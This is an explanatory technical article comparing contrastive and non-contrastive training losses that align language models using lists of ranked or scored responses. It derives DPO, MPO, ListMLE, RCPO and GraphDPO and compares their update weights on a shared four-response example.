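# Contrastive and non-contrastive losses for aligning language models with lists of responses

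## Background: learning from several responses to one prompt

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Given a prompt $x$, it generates a response $y$ one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers first train the model on large amounts of text and then, in supervised fine-tuning, on examples of good answers. Alignment training then uses judgements about responses, made by people or software, to make the responses people want more probable and the others less probable.

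The most common kind of judgement compares two responses to the same prompt, but many datasets have more than two per prompt. A *list* is the set of $K$ responses sampled for one prompt, together with their ranks or rewards. Several training losses (a loss is the number that training tries to minimize) take the whole list as input. Some of these losses raise the probability of the second-best response out of four, while others lower it.

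### How a list is made

A language model samples each token from a probability distribution, so running it $K$ times on one prompt usually gives $K$ different responses. A person or an automated system then has to judge them.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked contractors to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. They used the rankings to build InstructGPT, a precursor of ChatGPT. Ranking was faster than collecting comparisons one by one because a contractor read the prompt only once. The contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, so the rankings are noisy.

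A reward model, a network trained to predict human judgements, can replace the contractors. It usually returns a number, the reward, for any prompt and response. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a larger variant that compares two responses at a time. They sampled eight responses per prompt from a small fine-tuned model, used the reward model to estimate, for every pair, the probability that one response beats the other, and averaged each response's winning probabilities into a label between 0 and 1. The public dataset UltraFeedback uses a general chatbot instead of a reward model. GPT-4 rated four responses to each of about 64,000 instructions from 0 to 10, as Chen, He and colleagues (2024) describe in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*.

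For arithmetic and programming, an automatic checker is often enough to score responses. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a checker that looks only at the final answer of an arithmetic solution, or runs the generated program against tests, and returns 1 or 0. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) allows partial credit by breaking an instruction into a checklist and having a learned verifier go through the items, so a response that meets two of three requirements earns 2/3. With all-or-nothing rewards, a method that measures each response against its group has nothing to learn from when every response in the list passes or every one fails. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats checkers and human feedback as complements. Checkers give cleaner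 rewards, but these usually capture a narrow notion of quality, and subjective tasks still need human preferences.

It also matters which model wrote the responses. *On-policy* responses come from the current version of the model in training, and all others are *off-policy*. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) count ranked preference data collected beforehand as off-policy. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that even responses sampled from the starting model become off-policy as soon as training has changed that model. The losses work with either kind of data.

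### The objective and the implicit score

Suppose that a reward $r(x,y)$ is available for every response. Simply maximising it is risky, because a reward model is accurate only for responses resembling those it was trained on, and a model that strays far from them can collect high rewards for bad text. The standard objective therefore charges a price for straying:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

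Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the starting model. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a model that chooses actions, which in this case are responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models' distributions match and grows as they differ more. The number $\beta>0$ sets the weight of the KL penalty.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into the minimisation of

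$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition the quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is smallest, at zero, exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best policy multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward over the temperature $\beta$, and then normalises. Take two responses that were equally probable at the start and whose rewards differ by 1. At $\beta=1$ the better one ends up 2.7 times as probable as the other; at $\beta=0.1$, the default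 in Rafailov and colleagues' code, about 22,000 times.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, since it runs over every text the model could write. The way round this is to solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right, taken for whatever model is in training, is the *implicit score* of a response:

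$$s(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

with $\theta$ standing for the model's parameters. A score of zero means that the response is exactly as probable as before training, and a positive score that it has become more probable. The other term, $\beta\log Z(x)$, is the same for every response to one prompt, so it drops out of any difference between two rewards.

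Differences are all that the usual model of human choice needs. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, puts the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Replacing rewards by scores and taking the negative log-likelihood of an observed choice, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, gives the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

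$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big).$$

DPO thus trains the language model with an ordinary two-class classification loss, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Most of the list losses keep DPO's score $s$ and change only how they use the scores.

### What pairs leave out

DPO takes two responses at a time, so a list of four has to be turned into pairs. Zephyr, an open chat model trained on UltraFeedback, pairs the highest-rated response with one drawn at random from the other three. This leaves two responses unused, and the four ratings are not used after the pair is chosen. The alternative is to split the list into every possible pair. Rafailov and colleagues did this in one experiment, turning four completions of each film-review opening into six pairs.

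Splitting a ranking into pairs keeps all the responses but treats the pairs as independent, even though some follow from others. If a ranking puts A above B and B above C, the pair of A and C adds nothing new. Because of this overlap, InstructGPT's reward model overfit in a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, averaging also keeps longer lists from dominating training, since nine responses make 36 pairs and four make only six.

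Splitting a ranking into pairs can also make reward estimates less precise. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assumed that people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. Under that assumption, both methods converge on the true reward, but fitting the full ranking gives estimates with less variance than fitting the pairs from the same data. Their proof covers rewards that are linear in fixed features. A language model's score is highly nonlinear in its parameters, so the result gives reason to expect a gain from using whole lists but doesn't guarantee one.

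The size of the rewards is lost too. Liu, Qin and colleagues give the example of two lists, one with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A loss that uses only the order treats them identically, although the best response is far better than the worst in the first list and the three are nearly interchangeable in the second. This problem isn't limited to DPO, since a loss can fit the entire ranking and still ignore the sizes. Ties cause a related problem. If five of eight programs pass their tests, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain a success and a failure, and the other 13 provide no preference. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, warn that a method that requires a strict order will draw spurious training signals from such ties.

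It is less clear whether plain DPO performs any worse in practice with all the pairs than with one. Chen and colleagues tested DPO with several pairs per prompt on UltraFeedback, using a 7-billion-parameter model. Pairing the best response with each of the other three beat the baseline, the Zephyr recipe, in 58.1 per cent of comparisons, while using all six pairs won only 48.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues call the six-pair version harmful, which seems strong, because it scored slightly higher than the baseline on the chat benchmark MT-Bench (7.38 against 7.34). Liu, Qin and colleagues found that DPO improved when it used all the pairs of a longer list. The two experiments differ in the source of the responses, the judge and the size of the list, any of which could explain the disagreement.

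### Two meanings of "contrastive"

Papers on list losses use the word "contrastive" in two ways. In the narrow sense, a contrastive loss compares one preferred response with several dispreferred ones at once. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses this sense, following the literature on search engines, and lists "contrastive" as one option beside pairwise and full-ranking losses. In the broad sense, the word covers every loss that compares responses with each other. The survey by Gao and colleagues uses "pair-wise contrast" and "list-wise contrast" for methods of this kind, and "point-wise" for methods that judge one response at a time. *Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, 2026) also uses the broad sense. Its contrastive term compares a successful response with a failed one, and the alternative is to raise the likelihood of the successes alone.

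A method's name also does not reliably indicate whether its loss is contrastive. Chen and colleagues' method NCA has "noise contrastive" in its name because it descends from noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical technique in which a classifier predicts which of two sources a sample came from. But NCA's loss handles each response separately, so it would count as non-contrastive in the broad sense.

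The losses are clearer when sorted by what they compare. A *relative loss* depends only on the differences between scores in the list, which is the broad sense of "contrastive". There are three main kinds. A *one-against-rest loss* compares one preferred response with all the others, which is the narrow sense of "contrastive". A *full-ranking loss*, such as ListMLE or LambdaLoss, fits the order of the whole list. A *reward-matching loss* fits the model's distribution over the list to a distribution computed from the rewards. A *per-response loss* is not relative, because each response's term depends only on that response's own score. The three relative kinds are hard to tell apart until the list has at least three responses ($K \geq 3$), because on a list of two their standard versions all reduce to DPO (reward matching does so as its temperature goes to zero).

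### Update weights and a shared example

A convenient way to compare losses is to ask how hard each one pushes on each response. Write $s_1,\dots,s_K$ for the scores in a list. The *update weight* of response $i$ is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to its score:

$$w_i=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}.$$

Training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and by the chain rule that direction is $\sum_i w_i\nabla_\theta s_i=\beta\sum_i w_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$. A positive weight therefore pushes the response's probability up and a negative weight pushes it down. Gao and colleagues' survey uses a closely related quantity, the "gradient coefficient", to write reinforcement learning and supervised methods in one formula. A response's probability may not move in the direction its weight pushes it, because all responses share the same parameters,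 and two responses with many words in common tend to rise or fall together whatever their separate weights.

Relative losses have a property that is easy to check. Adding a constant $c$ to every score leaves all the differences alone, so the loss stays the same for every $c$, and its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero:

$$0=\frac{d}{dc}\,L(s_1+c,\dots,s_K+c)\Big|_{c=0}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i.$$

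The update weights of a relative loss always sum to zero, so any upward push on some responses is matched by an equal total downward push on others. The loss therefore does not constrain the overall level of the scores. It can fall even when all $K$ responses become less probable and texts that nobody sampled gain the lost probability, as long as the gaps between scores widen in the right direction. The weights of a per-response loss need not sum to zero, so it can push every response in the list the same way.

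We compare the losses on the same list of four responses, A to D, with rewards 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.0. We set $\beta$ to 1. Training has not begun, so the model equals the reference policy and all four scores are zero.

For DPO, take the best and the worst response as the pair. Differentiating the loss gives A the weight $\sigma(s_D-s_A)$ and D the same number with a minus sign. Both scores are zero and $\sigma(0)=0.5$:

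| Response | Reward | Score | DPO update weight, pair A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The weights shrink as the model scores A further above D. They are ±0.12 when A's score is 2 above D's, and ±0.88 when it is 2 below. Rafailov and colleagues consider this adjustment important because a version of the method without it could make the model's text degenerate. The calculation doesn't use the rewards themselves, so if the Zephyr recipe had randomly paired A with B, B would have received the full −0.5 despite its reward of 0.8.

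## Setting one preferred response or set against the rest

Pairing A with one of the other three responses at random leaves to chance which one gets pushed down. The simplest way to use the whole list is to set A against all three at once. The loss that does this is older than DPO and comes from representation learning, which trains networks to turn sounds, images or texts into useful vectors without human labels.

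### From InfoNCE to a list of responses

The loss is a form of InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Their network sees a context $c$, such as the first part of a speech recording, and $N$ candidate continuations. One candidate, $x_+$, is the true continuation and the others are random snippets. A function $f$ gives each candidate a positive number, and the loss is the usual one for a classifier that has to pick out the true candidate:

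$$L_{\mathrm{InfoNCE}}=-\log\frac{f(x_+,c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(x_j,c)}.$$

If candidate $i$ is the true one, it came from $p(x\mid c)$ and the others came from $p(x)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate $i$ is the true one is proportional to $p(x_i\mid c)/p(x_i)$, so the best possible $f$ is proportional to that ratio, whatever the number of candidates. Later work usually writes $f$ as the exponential of a similarity divided by a temperature, as *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) does.

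Developers of search engines train retrievers the same way, with a query as the context and the passage that answers it as the true candidate. A corpus can hold over a million passages, too many to encode at every step, so they compare the right passage with a small sample of wrong ones. Jin and colleagues apply this method to alignment by treating the prompt as the query and the response as the passage. The other responses in the list serve as the wrong passages.

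The Bayes argument doesn't carry over, though. In a list, all $K$ responses usually come from the same model, and the "true" one is simply the one that the judge liked best. The justification has to come from a model of choice instead. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a person picks the best response with probability proportional to $\exp(r)$, then picks again from what remains, and so on to the end. If we know only the first pick, we add up the probabilities of every ranking that starts with it. The later picks contribute a factor of one, because some order of the remaining responses must occur. What remains is the probability that response $b$ comes first:

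$$P(b\ \text{first})=\frac{\exp(r_b)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(r_j)}.$$

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) use this argument in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* to train language models that recommend films or books. *STAIF* (2026) applies the same simplification to training on complex instructions. With implicit scores in place of rewards, $Z(x)$ cancels as it does in DPO, and the negative log-likelihood is the one-against-rest loss:

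$$L_{\mathrm{1\text{-}rest}}=-\log\frac{\exp(s_b)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j)}.$$

This is the "contrastive" option in LarPO, the alignment method of Jin and colleagues. With two responses the fraction equals $\sigma(s_b-s_l)$, where $l$ is the rejected one, so the loss is DPO. For longer lists the same rearrangement gives

$$L_{\mathrm{1\text{-}rest}}=-\log\sigma\Big(s_b-\log\sum_{j\neq b}\exp(s_j)\Big).$$

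The log of the sum of exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum. It lies between the highest rejected score and that score plus $\log(K-1)$, so the loss is close to DPO against the rejected response that currently has the highest score.

Another method, DMPO, averages the rejected scores instead of taking their smooth maximum, so it pushes them all down equally. *Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on three recommendation datasets, and the smooth maximum gave better rankings on every measure.

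### Which responses it pushes up and down

Call response $i$'s share of the softmax $p_i=\exp(s_i)/\sum_j\exp(s_j)$. The loss is $-s_b+\log\sum_j\exp(s_j)$, and differentiating the second term with respect to $s_i$ gives $p_i$. The update weights are therefore

$$w_b=1-p_b,\qquad w_j=-p_j\quad\text{for } j\neq b.$$

In the shared example every score starts at zero, so each share is 0.25. A gets +0.75, and B, C and D get −0.25 each. The loss pushes down the second-best response, with a reward of 0.8, as much as the worst, with a reward of 0.

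Part of the fault lies with the labelling. A person who chose according to Plackett–Luce with these rewards would pick A as the best 37 per cent of the time and B 31 per cent. Averaged over many such people, B's starting weight would be slightly positive, at +0.06. A reward model with fixed scores picks A every time, so B never gets its turn. (Reward-matching losses repair this by putting the probabilities themselves into the label.)

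Once the scores differ, the loss gives the largest negative weights to the rejected responses with the highest scores. Suppose B's score has risen to 1 and D's has fallen to −1, while A and C are still at 0. The weights are then +0.80 for A, −0.53 for B, −0.20 for C and −0.07 for D. Chen, Tan and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a rejected item with a high score is the one the system is most likely to recommend by mistake. But their rejected items are randomly sampled titles, whereas the highest-scoring rejected response in an alignment list may be another good answer.

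Lowering B's score further would also always reduce the loss, which approaches zero only as the gap between A and every other response grows without limit. A's score has a ceiling because no probability can exceed one, so the probabilities of B, C and D would all have to go to zero, and in practice training stops long before that.

Choosing which responses go in the list can reduce the problem. In their main runs, Jin and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt and set the top one against the bottom three, so the second-best response never entered the loss. When they compared objectives, they sampled four and set the best against the other three, as in the example here. The loss still did better than pairwise DPO on most measures, so it can evidently work well despite penalizing good runners-up.

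### Several preferred responses at once

The direct remedy is to move B to the preferred side. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Multi-Preference Optimization* (MPO). Imagine drawing one response from the list with probability proportional to $\exp(s)$. MPO maximises the probability that the draw comes from the preferred set $Y^+$:

$$L_{\mathrm{MPO}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in Y^+}\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j)}.$$

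With a single preferred response this is the one-against-rest loss, and with one response on each side it is DPO.

When the responses have numerical rewards, those strictly above the mean are preferred and the rest are rejected. The mean in the example is 0.525, so A and B are set against C and D. Gupta and colleagues split the responses differently in their on-policy runs. They sampled five responses, set the top two against the bottom two and dropped the middle one.

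Let $P^+$ be the combined share of the preferred set. The update weights are

$$w_i=\frac{p_i}{P^+}-p_i\quad\text{for } i\in Y^+,\qquad w_j=-p_j\quad\text{for } j\notin Y^+.$$

At the start $P^+$ is 0.5, so A and B each get $0.25/0.5-0.25=+0.25$, and C and D each get −0.25. B now rises with A.

A and B don't necessarily keep rising together. If A's score has reached 2 while the others are still at 0, A's weight is +0.17 and B's is only +0.02. A alone already outweighs the rejected responses, so raising B would reduce the loss very little. *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) shows that a loss of this shape approximates a weak condition, that the highest preferred score exceed the highest rejected one. This may rarely matter at the settings Gupta and colleagues used. With $\beta=0.01$, a score of 2 means that a response has become $e^{200}$ times as probable as before, so the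 weights probably stay near their starting values throughout training.

The alternative is to take the logarithm for each preferred response separately and then add up, which gives all of them the same upward pull. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), a paper on image recognition, compares the two arrangements and keeps this one because it trains more stably. Mult-DPO has the same form for language models. With $k$ preferred responses, its loss is

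$$L_{\mathrm{Mult}}=-\sum_{i\in Y^+}s_i+k\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j).$$

Dividing the weights by $k$ gives $1/k-p_i$ for preferred responses and $-p_j$ for rejected ones. These match MPO's weights at the start. But with A at 2, B's weight is +0.40 and A's is −0.21, so the loss pushes A, the best response, back down.

Zhu, Steck and colleagues aimed for a stricter condition than MPO's, in which every preferred item outranks every rejected one. The exact Plackett–Luce probability of that event is a sum over all $k!$ orders of the preferred items, which soon becomes too long to compute. They prove that their loss is an upper bound on the exact loss and exceeds it by at most $(k-1)\log(1+P^+/P^-)$, where $P^-$ is the combined share of the rejected set. This guarantee weakens as successful training raises $P^+$. The downward pull on A comes from the approximation, because the exact loss would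 still push A slightly up at those scores.

### Weighting by distance from the mean

MPO treats a response just above the mean like one far above it. A variant, W-MPO, adds a term to each score before computing the same loss:

$$s_i'=s_i+\alpha\,|r_i-\bar r|,$$

where $\bar r$ is the list's mean reward and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This multiplies $\exp(s_i)$ by $\exp(\alpha|r_i-\bar r|)$, so responses far from the mean in either direction count for more. An appendix of the same paper gives a different formula, with the signed deviation $r_i-\bar r$ in place of the absolute one. The difference matters for rejected responses, as the starting weights for the shared example show (with $\alpha=1$):

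| Response | Reward | One against rest | MPO | W-MPO, absolute | W-MPO, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.28 | +0.18 |
| B | 0.8 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.15 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| D | 0.0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.29 | −0.14 |

The absolute deviation pushes D down harder than C, as Gupta and colleagues intend. The signed deviation reverses this order, because the push on a rejected response equals its share and the signed term shrinks the worst response's share most. The published code uses the absolute value, so the reported gains of W-MPO over MPO presumably come from that version.

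### Does bias fall with the number of responses?

Gupta and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for using more responses. For a measurable attribute of a response, such as length, they define bias as the difference between the attribute's average under the trained model and its average over all acceptable responses. They prove that the expected bias is at most $\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of preferred responses per prompt and $\sigma_{\max}$ bounds the attribute's standard deviation. If the lengths of acceptable responses have a standard deviation of 100 words, the bound is 100 words for one preferred response and 50 for four.

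The theorem assumes that the preferred responses are independent draws from the acceptable ones, that the attribute's variance has the same bound for every prompt, and that the model can represent the true distribution given enough data. The proof starts from the standard result that the average of $k$ independent draws typically differs from the true mean by about $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. It then sets the trained model's average equal to the average of the sampled responses, which gives the bound.

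The whole result depends on that second step, but nothing in the MPO loss supports it, and the proof never uses the loss. MPO raises the likelihood of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, so if the preferred ones tend to be longer, training can make the model's responses longer on average than the preferred ones. The equality would suit plain supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses much better.

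The independence assumption is doubtful too, since a reward model chose the preferred responses by comparing them with the rest of their list. If it gives long answers higher scores, sampling more responses won't remove that bias. Even if the errors were independent, the theorem would give little reason to sample more responses per prompt, because independent errors also cancel across prompts. With 64,000 prompts, roughly the size of UltraFeedback, a single preferred response for each would already reduce the error to about $\sigma_{\max}/253$. The case for MPO must therefore depend on its update weights and on experiments.

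### Labels, ties and wrong picks

The one-against-rest loss requires only a label for the best response, which a user's click or single choice can provide. MPO needs the responses split into two groups, which a thumbs-up button or a pass/fail checker does directly. W-MPO needs numerical rewards for which the size of the differences is meaningful.

Gupta and colleagues say MPO can work without a well-calibrated reward model. That holds when the groups come from labels or ranks, as in their split of the top two responses against the bottom two. The split at the mean is more sensitive to the size of the rewards. If A's reward rose from 1.0 to 3.0, the mean would rise to 1.025 and B would move to the rejected group, although its own reward hadn't changed.

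The set version handles ties better. When five of eight programs pass, the one-against-rest loss treats an arbitrary one of the five as preferred and pushes the other four down as hard as the three failures, at −0.125 each. MPO gives each success +0.075 and each failure −0.125. If all eight pass, none is above the mean, and MPO skips the list. MPO works less well when only some rewards equal the mean. With rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, it puts both middle responses in the rejected set, so the loss is one-against-rest again.

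A wrongly chosen best response does more damage when it is the only preferred response. If the judge confuses A with B, the one-against-rest loss gives B +0.75 and A −0.25, while MPO's weights don't change. If the judge overrates C so that it takes B's place in the preferred set, MPO pushes C up and B down by 0.25 each, but A's weight is still correct. The one-against-rest loss also pushes harder the more the model's scores disagree with the label. With A's score at 2 and the others at 0, a label that names C as best gives C +0.90 and A −0.71, whereas MPO with A and C as the preferred set gives C only +0.02. MPO doesn't reduce the effect of the opposite error, because a good response that the judge wrongly rejects gets minus its own share under either loss, so A would again receive −0.71.

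## Fitting the full order of the list

At the start of training, MPO pushes A and B up equally, although the judge ranked A higher, and it pushes C and D down equally. Full-ranking losses also use the order within each group. Most of them come from research on search engines, where programs rank documents for a query.

### A ranking as a series of choices

The one-against-rest loss uses only the first choice of the Plackett–Luce model. The probability of a whole ranking is the product of all the successive choices, with the responses numbered from best to worst:

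$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp(r_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp(r_j)}.$$

In the shared example, the first three choices have probabilities of 0.37, 0.49 and 0.57, and the last is certain because only D remains. A person whose choices follow the model would therefore give the order A, B, C, D about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for a random ordering.

With implicit scores in place of rewards, the negative log-likelihood is the loss called ListMLE (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimation):

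$$L_{\mathrm{ListMLE}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big(-s_k+\log\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp(s_j)\Big).$$

Each term is a one-against-rest loss on a shorter list than the term before. The first sets A against the other three, the second leaves A out and sets B against C and D, and the third sets C against D. Their update weights add up:

| Comparison | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B, C and D | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
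| B against C and D | | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| C against D | | | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| ListMLE (total) | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

B now rises, because being ranked above C and D pushes it up more than being ranked below A pushes it down. It can still fall later if its score passes A's. With B's score at 1, D's at −1, and A's and C's at 0, B's weight is −0.20, compared with −0.53 under the one-against-rest loss.

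D gets the strongest push because it loses every comparison. This imbalance grows with the length of the list. With eight responses, the best starts at +0.88 and the worst at −1.72, so much of the training signal goes into making the worst response less likely.

Rafailov and colleagues give this loss as the list version of DPO but, as Liu, Qin and colleagues note, report no experiments with it. Song and colleagues studied the same model more fully in their method, Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO). PRO and listwise DPO combine scores in the same way, and Liu, Qin and colleagues treat them as equivalent, but Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) point out in *Ordinal Preference Optimization* that the scores themselves differ.

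### Stopping after the first few choices

People can often name the best two responses out of five without being able to order the other three. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, handle such partial rankings with the Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO) framework. Under Plackett–Luce, RCPO keeps the first $k$ terms of ListMLE and drops the rest. One term gives the one-against-rest loss, and $K-1$ terms give ListMLE. With two terms, the starting weights in the shared example are +0.75, +0.42, −0.58 and −0.58, so the loss pushes C and D down equally. The number of responses can also vary from prompt to prompt.

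RCPO works with other models of choice too, provided that the probability of a ranking depends only on the rewards and is easy to differentiate. Tang and Feng's main alternative is a Mallows model, which assumes one central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. They measure that distance with the "reverse major index", because it gives a simple formula for choices:

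$$P(b\ \text{first})=\frac{\phi^{d}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{K-1}},$$

where $d$ is the number of responses in the list that the central ranking puts above $b$, and $\phi$, between 0 and 1, measures how much choices vary. If $\phi=0.5$, people pick the four responses 53, 27, 13 and 7 per cent of the time, however large or small the gaps in reward are.

For training, the order of the implicit scores stands in for the central ranking, so $d$ becomes the number of responses that score higher than the chosen one. A count has no useful derivative, so Tang and Feng replace each yes-or-no comparison with a logistic function:

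$$L_{\mathrm{Mallows}}=-\log\phi\,\sum_{j\neq b}\sigma(s_j-s_b).$$

The starting weights are the same as for the one-against-rest loss, apart from the factor $-\log\phi$, which is estimated separately for each prompt. The weights differ when the model's scores strongly contradict the label. If A's score has fallen to −2 while the others are at 0, the one-against-rest loss raises A's weight to +0.96, whereas the Mallows loss lowers it to +0.31. The lower weight limits the damage from a wrong label but also slows the correction of real errors.

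The top-$k$ version compares each ranked response with the next one down, and the $k$-th with all the unranked ones:

$$-\log\phi\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}(K-i)\,\sigma(s_{i+1}-s_i)+\sum_{j>k}\sigma(s_j-s_k)\right).$$

When all scores are equal, as at the start of training, the weights in the shared example are +0.75 for A and −0.25 for each of the others, for every value of $k$. B is therefore lowered along with C and D, although Tang and Feng describe the result as raising higher-ranked responses and lowering the others. B loses more from its comparison with A, which counts three times, than it gains from its comparisons with C and D. The second choice has its intended effect of raising B only after A has pulled ahead. With A's score at 2, B's weight is +0.19.

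In Tang and Feng's experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding a second choice raised the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 39.2 to 42.0 per cent with the Mallows model but lowered it from 41.3 to 40.1 per cent with Plackett–Luce. This win rate is the share of comparisons won against a baseline model, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers. With the Mallows model and five responses, adding a third choice lowered the win rate to 41.1 per cent, and adding a fourth lowered it to 39.9. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of weaker responses is harder to judge and so adds noise. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical problems, the differences between two, three and four choices were within the margin of error.

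### Ties and preference graphs

ListMLE needs a strict order, which a pass/fail checker can't provide. If five of eight programs pass and the software breaks ties arbitrarily, the tie-breaking alone makes the starting weights range from +0.88 to +0.12 among the five that pass and from −0.22 to −1.72 among the three that fail.

GraphDPO, the method that Liu, Sun and colleagues propose in *Beyond Pairs*, removes them. It represents the list as a graph with an arrow from each response to every response that is strictly worse. Tied responses have no arrow between them. Each response that beats at least one other then gets a one-against-rest term of its own, in which its only rivals are the responses it beats:

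$$L_{\mathrm{graph}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\Big(-s_i+\log\Big(\exp(s_i)+\sum_{j\,\text{worse than}\,i}\exp(s_j)\Big)\Big),$$

where the sum covers the $M$ responses that beat at least one other. In the example with eight programs, every success starts at +0.15 and every failure at −0.25. If there are no ties, the loss is ListMLE divided by $K-1$.

GraphDPO also improves on the set losses when there are only two groups. If A and B are preferred, C and D are rejected, and A's score has reached 2 while the others are still at 0, MPO almost stops pushing B up (+0.02) and Mult-DPO pushes A back down (−0.21). GraphDPO keeps pushing both up, and pushes B (+0.33) harder than A (+0.11) because B's score is lower. It can do this because neither response appears in the other's comparison.

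Liu, Sun and colleagues treat two responses as tied when they can't be compared, for example when two programs pass the same number of tests but not the same tests. When a verified solution is available, they add a separate term in which it beats every worse response. The term's weight starts at about $K/4$ to $K/3$, because few of the model's own attempts succeed early in training, and then falls to 1. The loss could also represent uncertain comparisons as arrows with fractional weights, but they did not test this.

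Rewards from a reward model have many decimal places and rarely tie. On lists without ties, GraphDPO is a rescaled ListMLE, unless the developer first groups the rewards into levels.

### All pairs

A different way to use the full order is to add up the DPO losses of all the pairs:

$$L_{\mathrm{pairs}}=-\sum_{r_i>r_j}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j).$$

At the start of training, every win adds 0.5 to a response's weight and every loss subtracts 0.5. With four responses ranked from A to D, A wins all three of its comparisons and gets +1.5, B wins two and loses one and gets +0.5, C gets −0.5, and D gets −1.5. Some implementations divide by the number of pairs, which doesn't change the ratios between the weights. The loss penalizes confusing C with D as much as confusing A with B.

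This loss doesn't need a strict order, because tied responses form no pair. Liu, Sun and colleagues criticise LiPO, the framework of Liu, Qin and colleagues, for assuming a strict order. The criticism applies to ListMLE, but not to LiPO's pairwise losses, which also skip ties.

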